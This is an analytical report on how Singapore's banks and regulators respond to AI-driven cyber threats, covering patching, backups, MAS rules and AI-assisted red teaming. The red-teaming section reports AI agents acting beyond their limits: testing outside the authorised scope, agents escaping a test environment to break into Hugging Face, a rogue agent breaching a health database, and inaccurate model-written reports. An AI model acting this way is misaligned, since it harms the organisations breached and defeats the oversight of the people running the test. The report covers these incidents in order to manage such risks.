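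No cloud provider or AI developer is a named member either, which is probably the more serious gap. A bank can't patch a cloud provider's systems, and AI developers decide who gets early access to their models. In the 2023 outage, the company running the data centre had to fix the fault, and neither that company nor Citi would have had a seat under the published membership. The list may not be complete, because MAS and ABS wrote that ACT "includes" members from the eight organisations. They also expect ACT to work with outside AI experts, but giving a briefing would not commit those experts to fixing problems.

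MAS and ABS also announced no deadlines, budget or commitment to publish. ACT has good reason to keep some of its work private, because a report on how a trial broke into a payment system would help criminals until the system was repaired. It could still publish its methods, the number of institutions taking part and a summary of which tools worked. Without at least that information, outsiders can't tell whether the task force is late, short of money or doing good work in private.

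### How ACT differs from earlier joint bodies

Banks in Singapore have cooperated on security for years. ABS's *Standing Committees* lists 34 committees, working groups and task forces, including one for cyber security and one for technology risk and resilience. Members of the cyber committee agreed the recommendations in ABS's guide to cloud computing, whose third version is *ABS Cloud Computing Implementation Guide 3.0* (2024). ABS also wrote guidelines on red teaming with MAS's support, according to finews.asia. In December 2025, ABS issued guides on disaster recovery and obsolete technology, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *ABS Issues Industry Guidelines for Disaster Recovery and Technology Obsolescence* described as part of a self-regulatory approach.

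This record makes it likely that ACT can produce competent guidance, but it also raises the question of why the cyber committee couldn't have done so. A plausible answer is that ACT puts MAS and the payment and market operators in the same group as the banks and has a mandate to try out tools, while the cyber committee is best known for producing documents.

The industry already has a body for sharing threat intelligence, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit owned by its member firms. When its Singapore centre opened, it supported 49 institutions in nine countries with round-the-clock threat information, training and monthly calls about regional threats, according to FS-ISAC (2017). In *FS-ISAC and CSA Partner to Enhance Cybersecurity in Singapore* (2018), the Cyber Security Agency announced an agreement with FS-ISAC to share intelligence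 and hold joint exercises. FS-ISAC later worked with MAS on a framework for responsible disclosure programmes at Singapore's banks, which give outsiders a proper way to report flaws.

FS-ISAC can warn a bank that criminals have started using a certain method, and ACT's trials could show which tools stop it. If ACT mostly passes on warnings, it will duplicate a service that many banks already have, so its trials deserve the most attention.

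The FS-ISAC centre was also easier to hold to account, because its founders had published an expected start date. *FS-ISAC and MAS Establish Asia Pacific (APAC) Intelligence Centre* (2016) gave this as the first half of 2017. The centre opened on 14 November 2017, more than four months late.

### What ACT had made public by December 2026

As far as the public record shows, ACT had published no guidance, trial results or progress report by 5 December 2026, and neither MAS nor ABS had announced a completed trial. In late August, ABS's *Cyber Security* page listed five documents, including the patching guide and the red-teaming guidelines, none of which was credited to ACT.

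Some other work is easy to mistake for the task force's. MAS itself issued the October guidelines on institutions' own use of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). A different ABS committee wrote the companion guide to generative AI controls, which is on ABS's *AI & Data Management* page. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), from 14 October, describes a separate task force with a similar purpose. The three national AI missions that Gan announced in November cover financial crime, lending to small businesses and safe transactions by AI agents.

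Four months of public silence does not yet mean that ACT has failed. The FS-ISAC centre took almost a year to go from announcement to opening, and ACT's members may be using results they have chosen not to publish. But AI models improved a great deal in those four months, and guidance that takes a year to write could be out of date when it appears. The action plans that MAS intends to require from key FIs give ACT a practical deadline. Banks can build on its guidance if it arrives while they are still writing those plans, but if it comes later, each bank will already have spent money working out its own answer.

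## Finding, testing and applying software fixes faster, and recovering from failures

Banks have had no guidance from ACT, so they have had to work from the advisory MAS sent to all financial institutions on 17 April 2026. In July, Chia acknowledged that the volume of fixes had made timely patching "very challenging" for system owners worldwide, including institutions in Singapore.

According to a consultancy's summary, Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026), two product launches prompted the advisory: Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for defensive security work. MAS expected other developers to follow and warned that access might not stay restricted. Its measures fall into six groups:

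- basic security, such as a second login check for administrators, timely patching, and dividing the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest;
- vulnerability and patch management that can keep up with AI, with temporary protection where a patch has to wait;
- backups that nobody can alter, tested recovery procedures, and a security team that can handle more threats;
- AI in the bank's own defences, from secure coding to incident response;
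- exchange of threat intelligence with other institutions;
- keeping track of new AI models.

The Cyber Security Agency's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued two days earlier to organisations in general, is more specific about where to begin. It advises them to fix critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems first, and to treat such flaws as urgent incidents instead of routine maintenance. Baker McKenzie noted that the advisory imposes no binding obligations, but suggested that organisations document what they do in response.

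A separate MAS Notice on Cyber Hygiene legally requires banks to apply security patches within a time commensurate with the risk, and to put other controls in place when no patch exists. The Notice doesn't set a fixed number of days, so the duty becomes stricter as attackers get faster, and a 30-day deadline that looked reasonable in 2022 is hard to defend now.

### Knowing every system

According to Oh, Tan Kiat How told Parliament in May that most breaches start from unmanaged assets, such as forgotten internet-facing systems, suppliers' components and cloud accounts that staff opened without approval. In June MAS proposed requiring a full inventory of hardware, software, cryptographic assets, and open-source and third-party components, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* (2026).

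Flaws are hardest to track in software that is built into other software. Suppose a bank buys a document-management product that uses one library to read images, and that library uses another to decompress them. A flaw in the decompression library exposes the bank, although the library appears in none of its purchase records. The Investment Management Association of Singapore (IMAS) pointed out in its *Response to Consultation Report* (2026) that one component may have hundreds of such dependencies, and that often only the supplier knows them. It asked MAS to confirm that a firm need only record which of its own systems rely on a component. That would be much less work, but in this example the bank would still have to wait for the supplier to say whether the flaw affected the product. For its most important systems, a bank can require the supplier by contract to provide a list of components.

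The Asia Securities Industry & Financial Markets Association, a regional trade body, wants inventories to focus on critical systems and material dependencies. ASIFMA (2026) also proposed leaving out non-production environments, the systems on which staff build and test software, though the same paragraph lists development and test environments among the assets to include according to risk. Limited staff time is a reason to start with critical systems, but it would be a mistake to stop there, because the forgotten machines that Tan Kiat How described are unlikely to be listed as critical. CSA tells organisations to identify every internet-facing development and test environment and either restrict access to it or disconnect it.

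A bank could reasonably keep a short record of every machine, with its owner, software version and exposure to the internet, and map dependencies in full only for critical systems. It can check these records by scanning its network. If the scan finds 5,000 machines and the records cover only 4,700, the bank's patching team may never patch the other 300.

### Scanning with AI models

When a bank scans its own software, it can give the model the source code, as Carlini and colleagues did in their tests of Mythos Preview. For software it has bought, it usually has only the compiled program, which models can also examine, but with less information. If the scan finds a flaw in a supplier's product, the bank can't write the patch itself, so it has to report the flaw privately and protect the system until the supplier responds.

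NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* suggests that developers use frontier models to review code, including the open-source parts, before releasing a software update. A flaw caught then is easy to fix because no customer depends on the new version yet. For systems already in use, CSA recommends continuous scanning that also looks for weak passwords and configuration mistakes. A bank that scanned only once a year would be unaware of most changes during the year. AI-assisted red teaming supplements this routine work.

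Tan Kiat How warned that AI tools can introduce vulnerabilities when an organisation connects them to sensitive data or code. A bank can limit this risk by giving the model a copy of the code and no ability to change live systems. It also needs to tightly restrict access to the scan results, because a list of unpatched flaws would spare an attacker much of the work of finding them.

### Confirming and ranking the findings

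Before a finding joins the queue, the bank has to confirm that it is real by reproducing the flaw on an isolated copy of the system. It also has to check that it runs the affected part and merge duplicate reports. Banks must also decide whether to count flaws or installations, since one flaw on 60 servers may need one patch but 60 installations. A team that changes its counting method halfway through the year can make its backlog appear to shrink without fixing anything.

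Most organisations have ranked flaws by severity, commonly with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Scores are usually available soon after disclosure and mean the same thing at every bank, but they don't account for whether a particular bank's copy of the software can be reached from outside. The alternative is to start with flaws that attackers are known to be using. This gives a much shorter list of flaws that pose a demonstrated danger, but a flaw is added only after someone has been attacked.

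The United States now combines the two approaches. On 10 June 2026 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones, CISA (2026) announced. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for the US government, lists the four factors:

- whether the system is exposed to the public internet;
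- whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw;
- whether an attacker can automate the exploit;
- how much control a successful attack gives.

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reported that lower-risk flaws get two weeks or two months.

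For example, a bank might have a flaw scored 9.8 on an isolated test server and another scored 7.5 on its customer login gateway. Attackers are already exploiting the second flaw with an automated tool. Ranking by severity would put the test server first, but the American factors rightly put the gateway first.

The directive doesn't bind Singapore's banks, but they can adapt its rule. It has no track record yet, because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines. Xiao and colleagues' laboratory results suggest that banks should change the rule to apply the three-day deadline even without a known attack, if a flaw is exposed, easy to exploit automatically and gives an attacker full control. Deferred flaws should also be reassessed whenever circumstances change, because models have become good at chaining several minor flaws into a serious attack.

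### How a backlog builds up

In an illustrative case, a bank confirms 400 software flaws a month and can fix 250, so its backlog grows by 150 a month and reaches 900 after six months. The bank takes 14 days to install a patch after its release, and attackers have a working exploit after five, so even a flaw that the bank starts on immediately is open to attack for nine days.

| Situation | Change in backlog per month | Days exposed, if work starts at once |
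|---|---|---|
| Starting point | +150 | 9 |
| Capacity doubles to 500 fixes | −100, until it is cleared | 9 |
| Patch time halves to 7 days | +150 | 2 |
| Both improvements | −100, until it is cleared | 2 |
| Both, but exploits take 1 day | −100, until it is cleared | 6 |

Doubling capacity clears the 900 old findings in nine months, but an urgent flaw still has to go through a 14-day process. Halving the patch time protects the system in the urgent case, but the backlog keeps growing as before. A bank that reports only its backlog or only its patch time to its board can look healthy while the other figure gets worse.

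The nine-day figure also assumes that the team handles the flaw ahead of its backlog. If the team took findings in order of arrival, a new one would wait 3.6 months behind 900 others before work on it began. Ranking findings by urgency spares dangerous flaws that wait, unless the urgent findings alone exceed 250 a month. The bank then needs more capacity or fewer systems.

A bank can fix more flaws without doubling its staff. One operating-system update may fix dozens of reported flaws, and retiring an old application removes all of its flaws. Much of the 14 days may also be waiting time. If a committee approves changes every second Wednesday, meeting daily for urgent patches could save a week. CSA recommends streamlining approvals for this reason.

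Managers should track repeat findings as well as the size of the backlog. Suppose a team patches a server, and a month later an automated process rebuilds it from an old template that still contains the flaw. The team then has to patch the same flaw again. If many findings come back this way, the bank has to fix its templates before it adds people.

### An immediate patch or a temporary shield

When a patch isn't ready or a bank can't install it immediately, the April advisory suggests virtual patching. The bank leaves the faulty program unchanged and adds a rule, usually in a firewall that inspects web traffic, to block requests that would trigger the flaw. For example, if a program fails when it receives a file name longer than 500 characters, the firewall can reject any request that contains one.

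A bank can put this kind of shield in place in hours, while a patch takes days. The shield needs no restart, and the bank can remove it quickly if it causes trouble. It may also be the only option until the vendor publishes a fix. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Frontier artificial intelligence*, tells organisations to assume that AI-driven attacks may exploit flaws much faster than vendors can publish fixes.

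A firewall rule protects against less than a patch does. It blocks the attack its author had in mind, but an attacker may find another way to trigger the same flaw, perhaps by using an AI model to generate variations until one gets through. The rule also doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the program from inside the network without passing through the firewall. If it is too broad, it will block real customers.

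In the illustrative bank above, a shield installed on day two would close most of the nine-day gap while testing continued, but the bank should still patch on day 14. In practice, a shield makes the problem feel solved, and staff move on. If every shield has an owner and an expiry date, the bank can count those that have expired or been repeatedly extended to see how many repairs it has given up on.

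### Testing and deploying without causing an outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers' Windows computers a routine but faulty update to the rules its software uses to recognise attacks. The new rules needed 21 pieces of input and the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed about 8.5 million machines, many of which had to be repaired by hand.

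CrowdStrike had checked the update with an automated tool that itself had a bug, and had released this type of update to everyone at once. A staged release would have limited the damage even though the testing failed. If the first stage had reached 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release.

Singapore's banks have caused outages with their own changes. On 5 May 2023, a coding error in a DBS maintenance program reduced system capacity, and customers lost digital banking and some ATM services. After another outage that October, MAS ordered DBS to pause non-essential IT changes for six months. In its June 2026 consultation, MAS attributed a significant number of IT incidents at financial institutions to poor change management, Rahmat Lim & Partners reported. MAS proposed that institutions test all changes to critical systems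 before deploying them, and have a way to recover if a change goes wrong.

That proposal and the April advisory make opposing demands, and a bank has to meet both. ASIFMA asked for an exception where testing "is not applicable", such as when deleting user accounts or restarting infrastructure. Those examples are sensible, but ASIFMA also wants wider exemptions based on each firm's own assessment of risk. These could easily make the rule ineffective, because engineers under pressure will judge most patches to be low-risk.

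Shortening the tests is better than granting an exemption. Full testing might take a week and cover every function, the connections to other systems and performance under heavy load. A shortened test might take two hours and check only that customers can log in, see the right balance and make a payment. The shorter test suits a patch to an internet-facing web server, where waiting is dangerous and the old version is easy to restore. A change to the database that holds account balances warrants the full test, with a shield in place meanwhile, because a mistake can corrupt records that reinstalling the old software won't restore.

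Either test is faster if the bank has prepared for it. CSA recommends testing patches in isolated environments and automating their installation where feasible. Building a realistic copy of the payment system takes months, so a bank that waits for an urgent patch before starting won't have one ready in time.

The bank can install the patch on a few live machines first, watch for errors and then extend it to the rest. If two identical servers share the work, the bank can patch one while the other keeps running. Installing in stages leaves the last machines exposed for longer, so for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the stages may have to last hours instead of the usual days. If more patches start to fail and need reversing as the bank speeds up, it has cut testing too far, but if none ever do, it may be testing more than it needs to.

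### Backups that an intruder can't alter

Attackers seeking a ransom often target backups first, because a bank that can restore its data has less reason to pay. MAS therefore proposed in June that institutions keep an "immutable or offline" backup of the data behind their relevant business services, and asked whether it should require both. An immutable backup cannot be changed or deleted for a set period, even by an administrator. An offline backup has no connection to the network.

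Both trade bodies want institutions to be free to choose either immutable or offline copies. According to IMAS, cloud services increasingly provide immutable storage as a standard feature, whereas offline copies usually need separate equipment and may take too long to restore. Offline copies also tend to be older. If a bank makes an offline copy at midnight and an attacker corrupts its records at six in the evening, it has to reconstruct 18 hours of transactions from other sources. If it made an immutable copy every 15 minutes, it would lose at most 15 minutes of transactions.

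The argument for requiring both immutable and disconnected copies is that an immutable copy still depends on the storage system working as intended. A flaw in that system, or a stolen account with control over the whole cloud service, could put every immutable copy at risk, while a disconnected copy would survive. IMAS accepts that critical systems might need both where the risk is high. That seems the right threshold, since a daily offline copy of account balances is small compared with everything a bank stores.

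ASIFMA goes further and suggests that firms could use other controls, such as strong encryption and access restrictions. These are poor substitutes. Encryption stops an intruder from reading a backup but not from deleting it, and access restrictions fail when the intruder has stolen an administrator's login, which is the situation the backup is meant for.

How long a bank keeps its backups also matters. If an intruder spends 40 days inside a network before doing any damage and the bank keeps 30 days of backups, every backup may contain the intruder's software. A bank also only knows that a backup works once it has restored one. Restoring a 40-terabyte database at five terabytes an hour takes eight hours, not including time to check the contents, and a bank that had never timed a restore might have promised its regulator that it would take four hours.

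Backups don't help when data is stolen. On 3 December 2026 MAS put the financial sector on heightened alert after intruders stole customers' personal information from UOB Kay Hian, a brokerage, and Azalea, a private equity investment firm. Both firms said that customers' assets were safe and that operations were normal, according to AsiaOne's *UOB Kay Hian, Azalea cyberattacks* (2026). MAS said the breaches came amid a global rise in attacks, and that AI tools had let attackers hit more targets more quickly. MAS was still working with the two firms to identify the root causes, so it isn't known whether AI or an unpatched flaw played a part in either case.

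### The binding rules on downtime and reporting

MAS's Notices on Technology Risk Management set the most important limits for when systems fail. The 11 notices each cover a different class of institution, including banks, insurers, capital markets firms and financial advisers, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Proposes Amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management*. In February 2024, MAS extended one of them to companies that deal in digital tokens, after IT disruptions had hurt those companies' customers, as Linklaters' *Implementation of the Technology and Cyber Risk Measures for DPT Services* explains.

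Each critical system may have no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12-month period. The institution must aim to recover each critical system within four hours of a failure, and test at least once a year that it can. It must notify MAS within one hour of discovering a serious incident and submit a report on the cause and impact within 14 days.

The outage at DBS and Citi in October 2023 far exceeded the downtime limit. The data centre they shared overheated, and both banks, which had recovery plans, tried to switch to their backup sites. The minister Alvin Tan told Parliament the following month that a network misconfiguration had delayed the switch at DBS and connectivity problems had delayed it at Citi. Customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and ATM transactions, and services did not fully return until the next morning.

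The main amendments that MAS proposed on 10 June 2026, and the industry's replies, are these:

| Subject | Proposal | Industry's main request |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | Count partial and intermittent disruptions towards the four hours | Count only disruptions with a material effect |
| System changes | Test every change to a critical system first | Exemptions based on risk |
| Backups | Keep an immutable or offline copy of crucial data | Let each firm choose, with no fixed frequency |
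| Inventory | List all IT assets and components | Concentrate on critical systems |
| Monitoring | Watch critical systems continuously, with set thresholds for alerts | Let firms design their own methods |
| Incident management | Preserve evidence and tell senior management promptly | Apply this only to significant incidents |

The downtime proposal could have the largest effect. MAS found that some institutions had left partial and intermittent disruptions out of their totals. Suppose one payment in five fails for six hours. A bank that counts only complete outages would record no downtime. If it had to count all six hours, this one incident would put it over the annual limit. If it weighted the disruption by the share of failed payments, it would record 1.2 hours. IMAS asked MAS how to add up intermittent disruptions. The final Notices need to specify a method, because otherwise two banks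 could report very different totals for the same fault.

If each emergency patch interrupts a system for 20 minutes and that time counts as unscheduled downtime, 12 patches use up the year's allowance, and the bank would have a reason to delay further patches. ASIFMA wants MAS to say that security patching is not unscheduled downtime. A blanket exclusion would let a bank classify a CrowdStrike-style outage as maintenance, but MAS could exclude patching during maintenance periods the bank has announced and still count any overrun or failure.

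ASIFMA also objected to notifying MAS within one hour, although IMAS correctly describes this as an existing obligation. ASIFMA's members prefer the clock to start once a firm has judged the incident to be material, and they pointed to 24-hour limits in the European Union and Britain. But a fault at one bank may be the first sign of an attack on software that others use, and MAS can't warn them until it hears about the fault. Because early reports will often be incomplete or wrong, the first notice can be short, with a fuller report to follow. MAS's current reporting system already works this way. According to the regulatory monitor *Live Updates*, since 1 February 2026 institutions have followed up their initial notice with a full submission through an MAS online platform.

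The consultation closed on 31 July, and MAS does not appear to have published final Notices by early December. It proposed that they take effect 12 months after publication, so they are unlikely to apply before December 2027. IMAS asked for 18 to 24 months for the harder items, such as mapping dependencies and building new backup systems. Until then, the existing limits on downtime, recovery and reporting remain in force.

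### Keeping payments going while a bank recovers

Even if a bank recovers within four hours, its customers have no service until then. Stand-in processing reduces the harm by letting another system approve payments in the meantime. Normally, when a customer taps a card in a shop, the payment network checks with the bank that the account has enough money. If the bank doesn't respond, the stand-in system approves the payment under rules agreed beforehand, records it, and sends the record to the bank when the bank's systems are working again.

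The bank risks a loss because some of those customers won't have the money, but a spending limit caps it. As an illustration, if 200,000 customers could each spend up to S$100 during an outage, the bank would be owed at most S$20 million, and money already in the accounts would cover nearly all of that. A higher limit would help more customers, but the bank would lose more when something went wrong.

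The NETS arrangement for contactless debit payments works this way. In July Chia said MAS was discussing similar arrangements with major banks for their digital retail payments, so that customers could keep making payments and transfers while a bank's main systems were down. Transfers are harder to cover than shop purchases because a fraudster who receives a FAST transfer can move the money on before the customer's bank is back to check it. If an attack caused the outage, the bank may not know which logins it can still trust. Low limits would help, and so would allowing transfers only to people the customer has paid before.

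The stand-in system also has to be independent of whatever failed. If it runs in the same data centre as the main system, or on the same unpatched software, it is likely to fail too.

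## Testing internet-facing systems with AI-assisted red teaming

On 1 July 2026 MAS introduced a requirement for key financial institutions to carry out AI-assisted red teaming on their critical internet-facing systems, such as a bank's online login page. According to Chia, institutions must use advanced AI models to look for ways criminals could disrupt critical services or reach sensitive customer data. The wider industry will then hear what they learned.

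### What MAS has made public, and what it hasn't

Chia's few sentences in July appear to be the fullest public account of the requirement. MAS does not seem to have published its text, and those sentences lack much of what a bank would need for planning.

| Point | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | MAS calls it a "requirement" | Whether it is a Notice, a Directive or something else |
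| Institutions | "Key FIs" | The definition or list |
| Systems | Critical internet-facing systems | How to decide which are critical, and whether systems run by suppliers count |
| Model | "Advanced AI models" | Any minimum capability |
| Frequency | Nothing | Whether the exercise is annual, one-off or tied to system changes |
| Deadline | Nothing | When the first exercise has to be finished |
| Reporting | The industry will receive the lessons | What goes to MAS, and in what form |

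MAS introduced the requirement on 1 July, but that date is not the deadline. The institutions concerned presumably have the details. Other institutions can treat the exercise as good practice, because the April advisory had already asked financial institutions in general to use AI in security testing.

### How it differs from other security tests

A vulnerability scan automatically checks a system against a list of known flaws and bad settings. A bank can run one every day, but the scan doesn't establish whether an intruder could exploit what it finds. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a penetration test as one in which authorised testers imitate an attacker to find weaknesses and judge the damage they could do. The testers have to decide which leads to follow, how much proof a finding needs, and when they are about to leave the part of the network they have permission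 to test. A conventional red team starts from a goal, such as reaching the payment system, and usually doesn't tell most of the security staff about the test, so that the bank also learns whether anyone notices.

Suppose a scan flags an outdated component on a bank's login page. A penetration tester might show that the component exposes an internal file. A red team might use that file to reach customer records, and report that the monitoring team took nine hours to respond.

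The exercise Chia described has the goals of a red team exercise but, like a penetration test, covers only a defined set of systems. Chia didn't mention testing whether the security team detects the intrusion. A bank could probably satisfy the description without testing detection, but it would learn nothing about its response.

### How AI agents compare with human testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic comparison, in which ten professionals and several AI agents tested a large university's live computer science networks, with about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 for at least ten hours' work and counted only the agents' first ten hours. They also built one of the agent systems, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models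 and a separate module checks findings before submission.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, combined | 71 | 69 | 3% |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 18% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 45% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 20% |

Three other agents submitted nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled early on.

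The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rewarded both severity and technical difficulty. It cost $59 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour that Lin and colleagues advertise is the cost of the GPT-5 version, and nearly half of that version's findings were false.

People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS couldn't operate well. ARTEMIS got into an old server that every professional had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page. In one false finding, it mistook a page that loaded normally for a successful login. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main problem was knowing where to look. A bank can partly address this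 by giving the model the system's documentation.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, and the sample was too small for firm statistics. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. A bank shouldn't use these false-positive rates for planning, but should expect to have to measure its own.

Yu and colleagues studied people working with AI, which is closer to what MAS is asking for. They matched 40 testers into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one member of each pair Claude Code, a coding agent running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other had no AI help. Each tester spent eight hours on an identical copy of a simulated network, most of which they couldn't reach directly from outside.

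The testers with AI produced more valid findings on more machines, and more of them got results inside the internal network, but a tester without AI had the highest individual score. The same model working alone for the same time never got a foothold on an internal machine. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better alone in AISI's test, although it started with a foothold. Testing outside the authorised scope rose sharply among the testers with AI. This is the most worrying result for a bank, because it means that having a human operator did not keep the model within scope.

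Banks can already buy this kind of testing as a service. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud business began selling an autonomous penetration-testing agent in March.

### Which models Singapore's banks can get

In May, Singapore's government did not have access to Mythos and, as far as it knew, neither did the local banks. Ngui, Wee and Li (2026) reported for Reuters that the American banks Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase already had the model or were testing it. Anthropic also promised access to British financial institutions, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*.

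The US government then also began controlling access. In June it shut down Anthropic's latest model. CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic’s latest Claude AI model* (2026) linked the shutdown to officials' realisation of how powerful such models had become. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos, to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). There were more than 100 of these partners, and the headline of The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) describes them as US organisations.

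Singapore's position improved somewhat in October, when Anthropic opened an office there and signed an agreement with the digital development ministry on testing and evaluation. The agreement gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models. But any organisation can apply to the company's cyber verification programme, according to Koh (2026) in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Young and Yeo (2026) reported in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* that the company also wants to run its frontier models on computers in Singapore but has given no date.

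By early December there appeared to be no public report of a Singapore bank using Mythos. Koh lists DBS among the companies Anthropic already works with, but that work could involve an ordinary business product. Banks have good reason to keep quiet about their security tools, and a foreign bank's Singapore branch might benefit from its parent's access without a public announcement.

The gap matters less than it did in May because generally available models have improved so much. A bank's main obstacle may now be the safeguards on those models, which can block legitimate testing as well as criminal use. Yu and colleagues chose their DeepSeek model partly because it would do authorised work with few interruptions. A bank therefore has three kinds of model to consider.

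| | Restricted | Generally available | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Often the strongest, with fewer refusals for approved users | Very strong, but safeguards may interrupt a test | Four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, by AISI's July estimate |
| Confidentiality | System details and findings usually pass through the supplier's service | The same, so the terms on storage and reuse matter | Everything can stay on the bank's own machines |
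| Foreign dependence | The supplier or its government can refuse or withdraw access | The supplier can change or withdraw the model | Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but the chips come from abroad |

Hosting a closed model in Singapore would keep the data in the country, but the supplier would still control the model. Open-weight models don't make a bank fully independent either, because it needs chips to run them. In November the United States introduced new restrictions and licensing requirements on sales of advanced chips to Singapore, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026), though the minister Josephine Teo said legitimate businesses would keep their access. The government is also building some of its own testing tools in-house to avoid relying on a single provider, Oh reported.

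Most banks would probably do best with two models, the strongest hosted model they can get for most of the work and an open-weight model for systems whose details they won't send to a supplier.

### From authorisation to the end of the run

The bank first sets the scope of the test by listing the systems, the permitted accounts and hours, and the forbidden actions. A senior person with authority over those systems signs the list. Singapore's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and a bank can't give permission on someone else's behalf. If its login page runs on a cloud service, the provider's terms have to allow the test, and if its app connects to FAST, the test has to stop at the connection unless BCS agrees.

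Written instructions are not enough to keep the model to that list. Yu and colleagues found that the targets a model treated as permissible could change during a test. A network rule that blocks every address outside the scope is much safer, because it doesn't depend on the model's output or the tester's judgment.

Next the bank picks the model and the tester. It should record the model's exact version and settings, since the results apply only to those. The tester needs enough skill to do the work without the model, or they won't recognise a bad finding. If a supplier provides the model, the contract should cover where data goes, how long the supplier keeps it, and how quickly it reports incidents. Singapore's government similarly asked AI companies in October for full and immediate transparency after a rogue OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database, according to Chee (2026),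 in *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*. MAS's October Guidelines hold institutions accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver, CNA reported. It isn't obvious that this covers a testing tool, but a bank would be unwise to assume it could hold its supplier responsible instead.

The bank needs to protect live services and customer data before testing starts. Lin and colleagues warn that even an ordinary scan of a large network can slow a service down much as an attack would, and some tests can alter or delete records. The bank can run the riskiest tests on a copy filled with invented customer data, then use the live system only to check what it can't confirm on the copy. Because the copy will never match the live system exactly, skipping live tests would leave gaps. During live tests, the bank can limit the rate of requests and work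 at quiet hours. If a test causes an outage, the downtime may count towards the four hours a year that MAS allows.

In the university study, a researcher watched each agent throughout and a member of the IT department watched the network. They could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's connection. No agent in the study went out of scope. But according to Koh, OpenAI disclosed in July that, to complete a task, its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software. A bank should give the power to stop the test to someone responsible for the service, because the tester has a reason to carry on.

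The tester keeps a timestamped log of every action so that the security team can tell the test from a real intrusion on the same day. The tester should also do no more than is needed to prove that an attack path works. If the bank has planted a dummy customer record, reading that record is enough, and nobody has to open a real customer's file.

### Confirming, repairing and retesting

Suppose the run reports 200 findings, 30% of them are valid, and each finding takes two hours to check. The bank needs 400 hours to separate the 60 real flaws from the 140 false findings, which is ten working weeks for one person or two for five people. The false findings take up 280 of those hours, and the bank spends an average of six hours and 40 minutes checking findings for each flaw it confirms.

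As with repairs, staff should start with the findings that would do the most harm if true, whatever order they arrived in.

A second model could screen the findings first. Suppose it discards 100 of the false findings and six real ones. Staff then have 94 left to check, which takes 188 hours, so the bank saves 212 hours but misses six real flaws. The bank can estimate how many it missed by having someone check a random 20 of the 106 discarded findings. This would take 40 hours and on average turn up about one real flaw, which would suggest there are more.

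The person who confirms a finding should reproduce it from the evidence rather than rely on the model's description. Yu and colleagues found that reports written by the model could be inaccurate or incomplete even when people had worked with it. Confirmed flaws then go into the bank's ordinary repair queue, where they are ranked with all other repairs.

Someone other than the person who made the repair should do the retest. Repeating the original steps shows only that those steps no longer work, so the tester should also use the model to search for another way to the same result. Repairs that block one path but leave a near-identical one open are common enough to justify the extra day.

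The final report should give the board and MAS the scope, the exclusions, the model versions, the hours spent, any tasks the model refused, and the numbers of findings reported, confirmed, repaired and still open. The version for other institutions can describe the kind of weakness and how the bank found it, leaving out addresses and working exploits.

### Why a clean report is weak evidence of safety

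In the university study, the ten professionals together found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but no individual found more than 13. Most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. A competent report from any one of the ten could still have missed about three-quarters of the 49, or more.

If 100 of 200 systems each contain one serious flaw, and a test has a one-in-four chance of finding it, the test catches 25 of the flawed systems and misses 75. The 100 sound systems also pass, so 175 systems get a clean report, and 43% of those have a serious flaw, down from 50% before the test. If the test caught nine flaws in ten, only 9% of the systems with clean reports would be flawed. A bank's exercise should do better than one in four because it covers far fewer than 8,000 machines, but the bank can conclude little from a clean report unless it knows its own detection rate.

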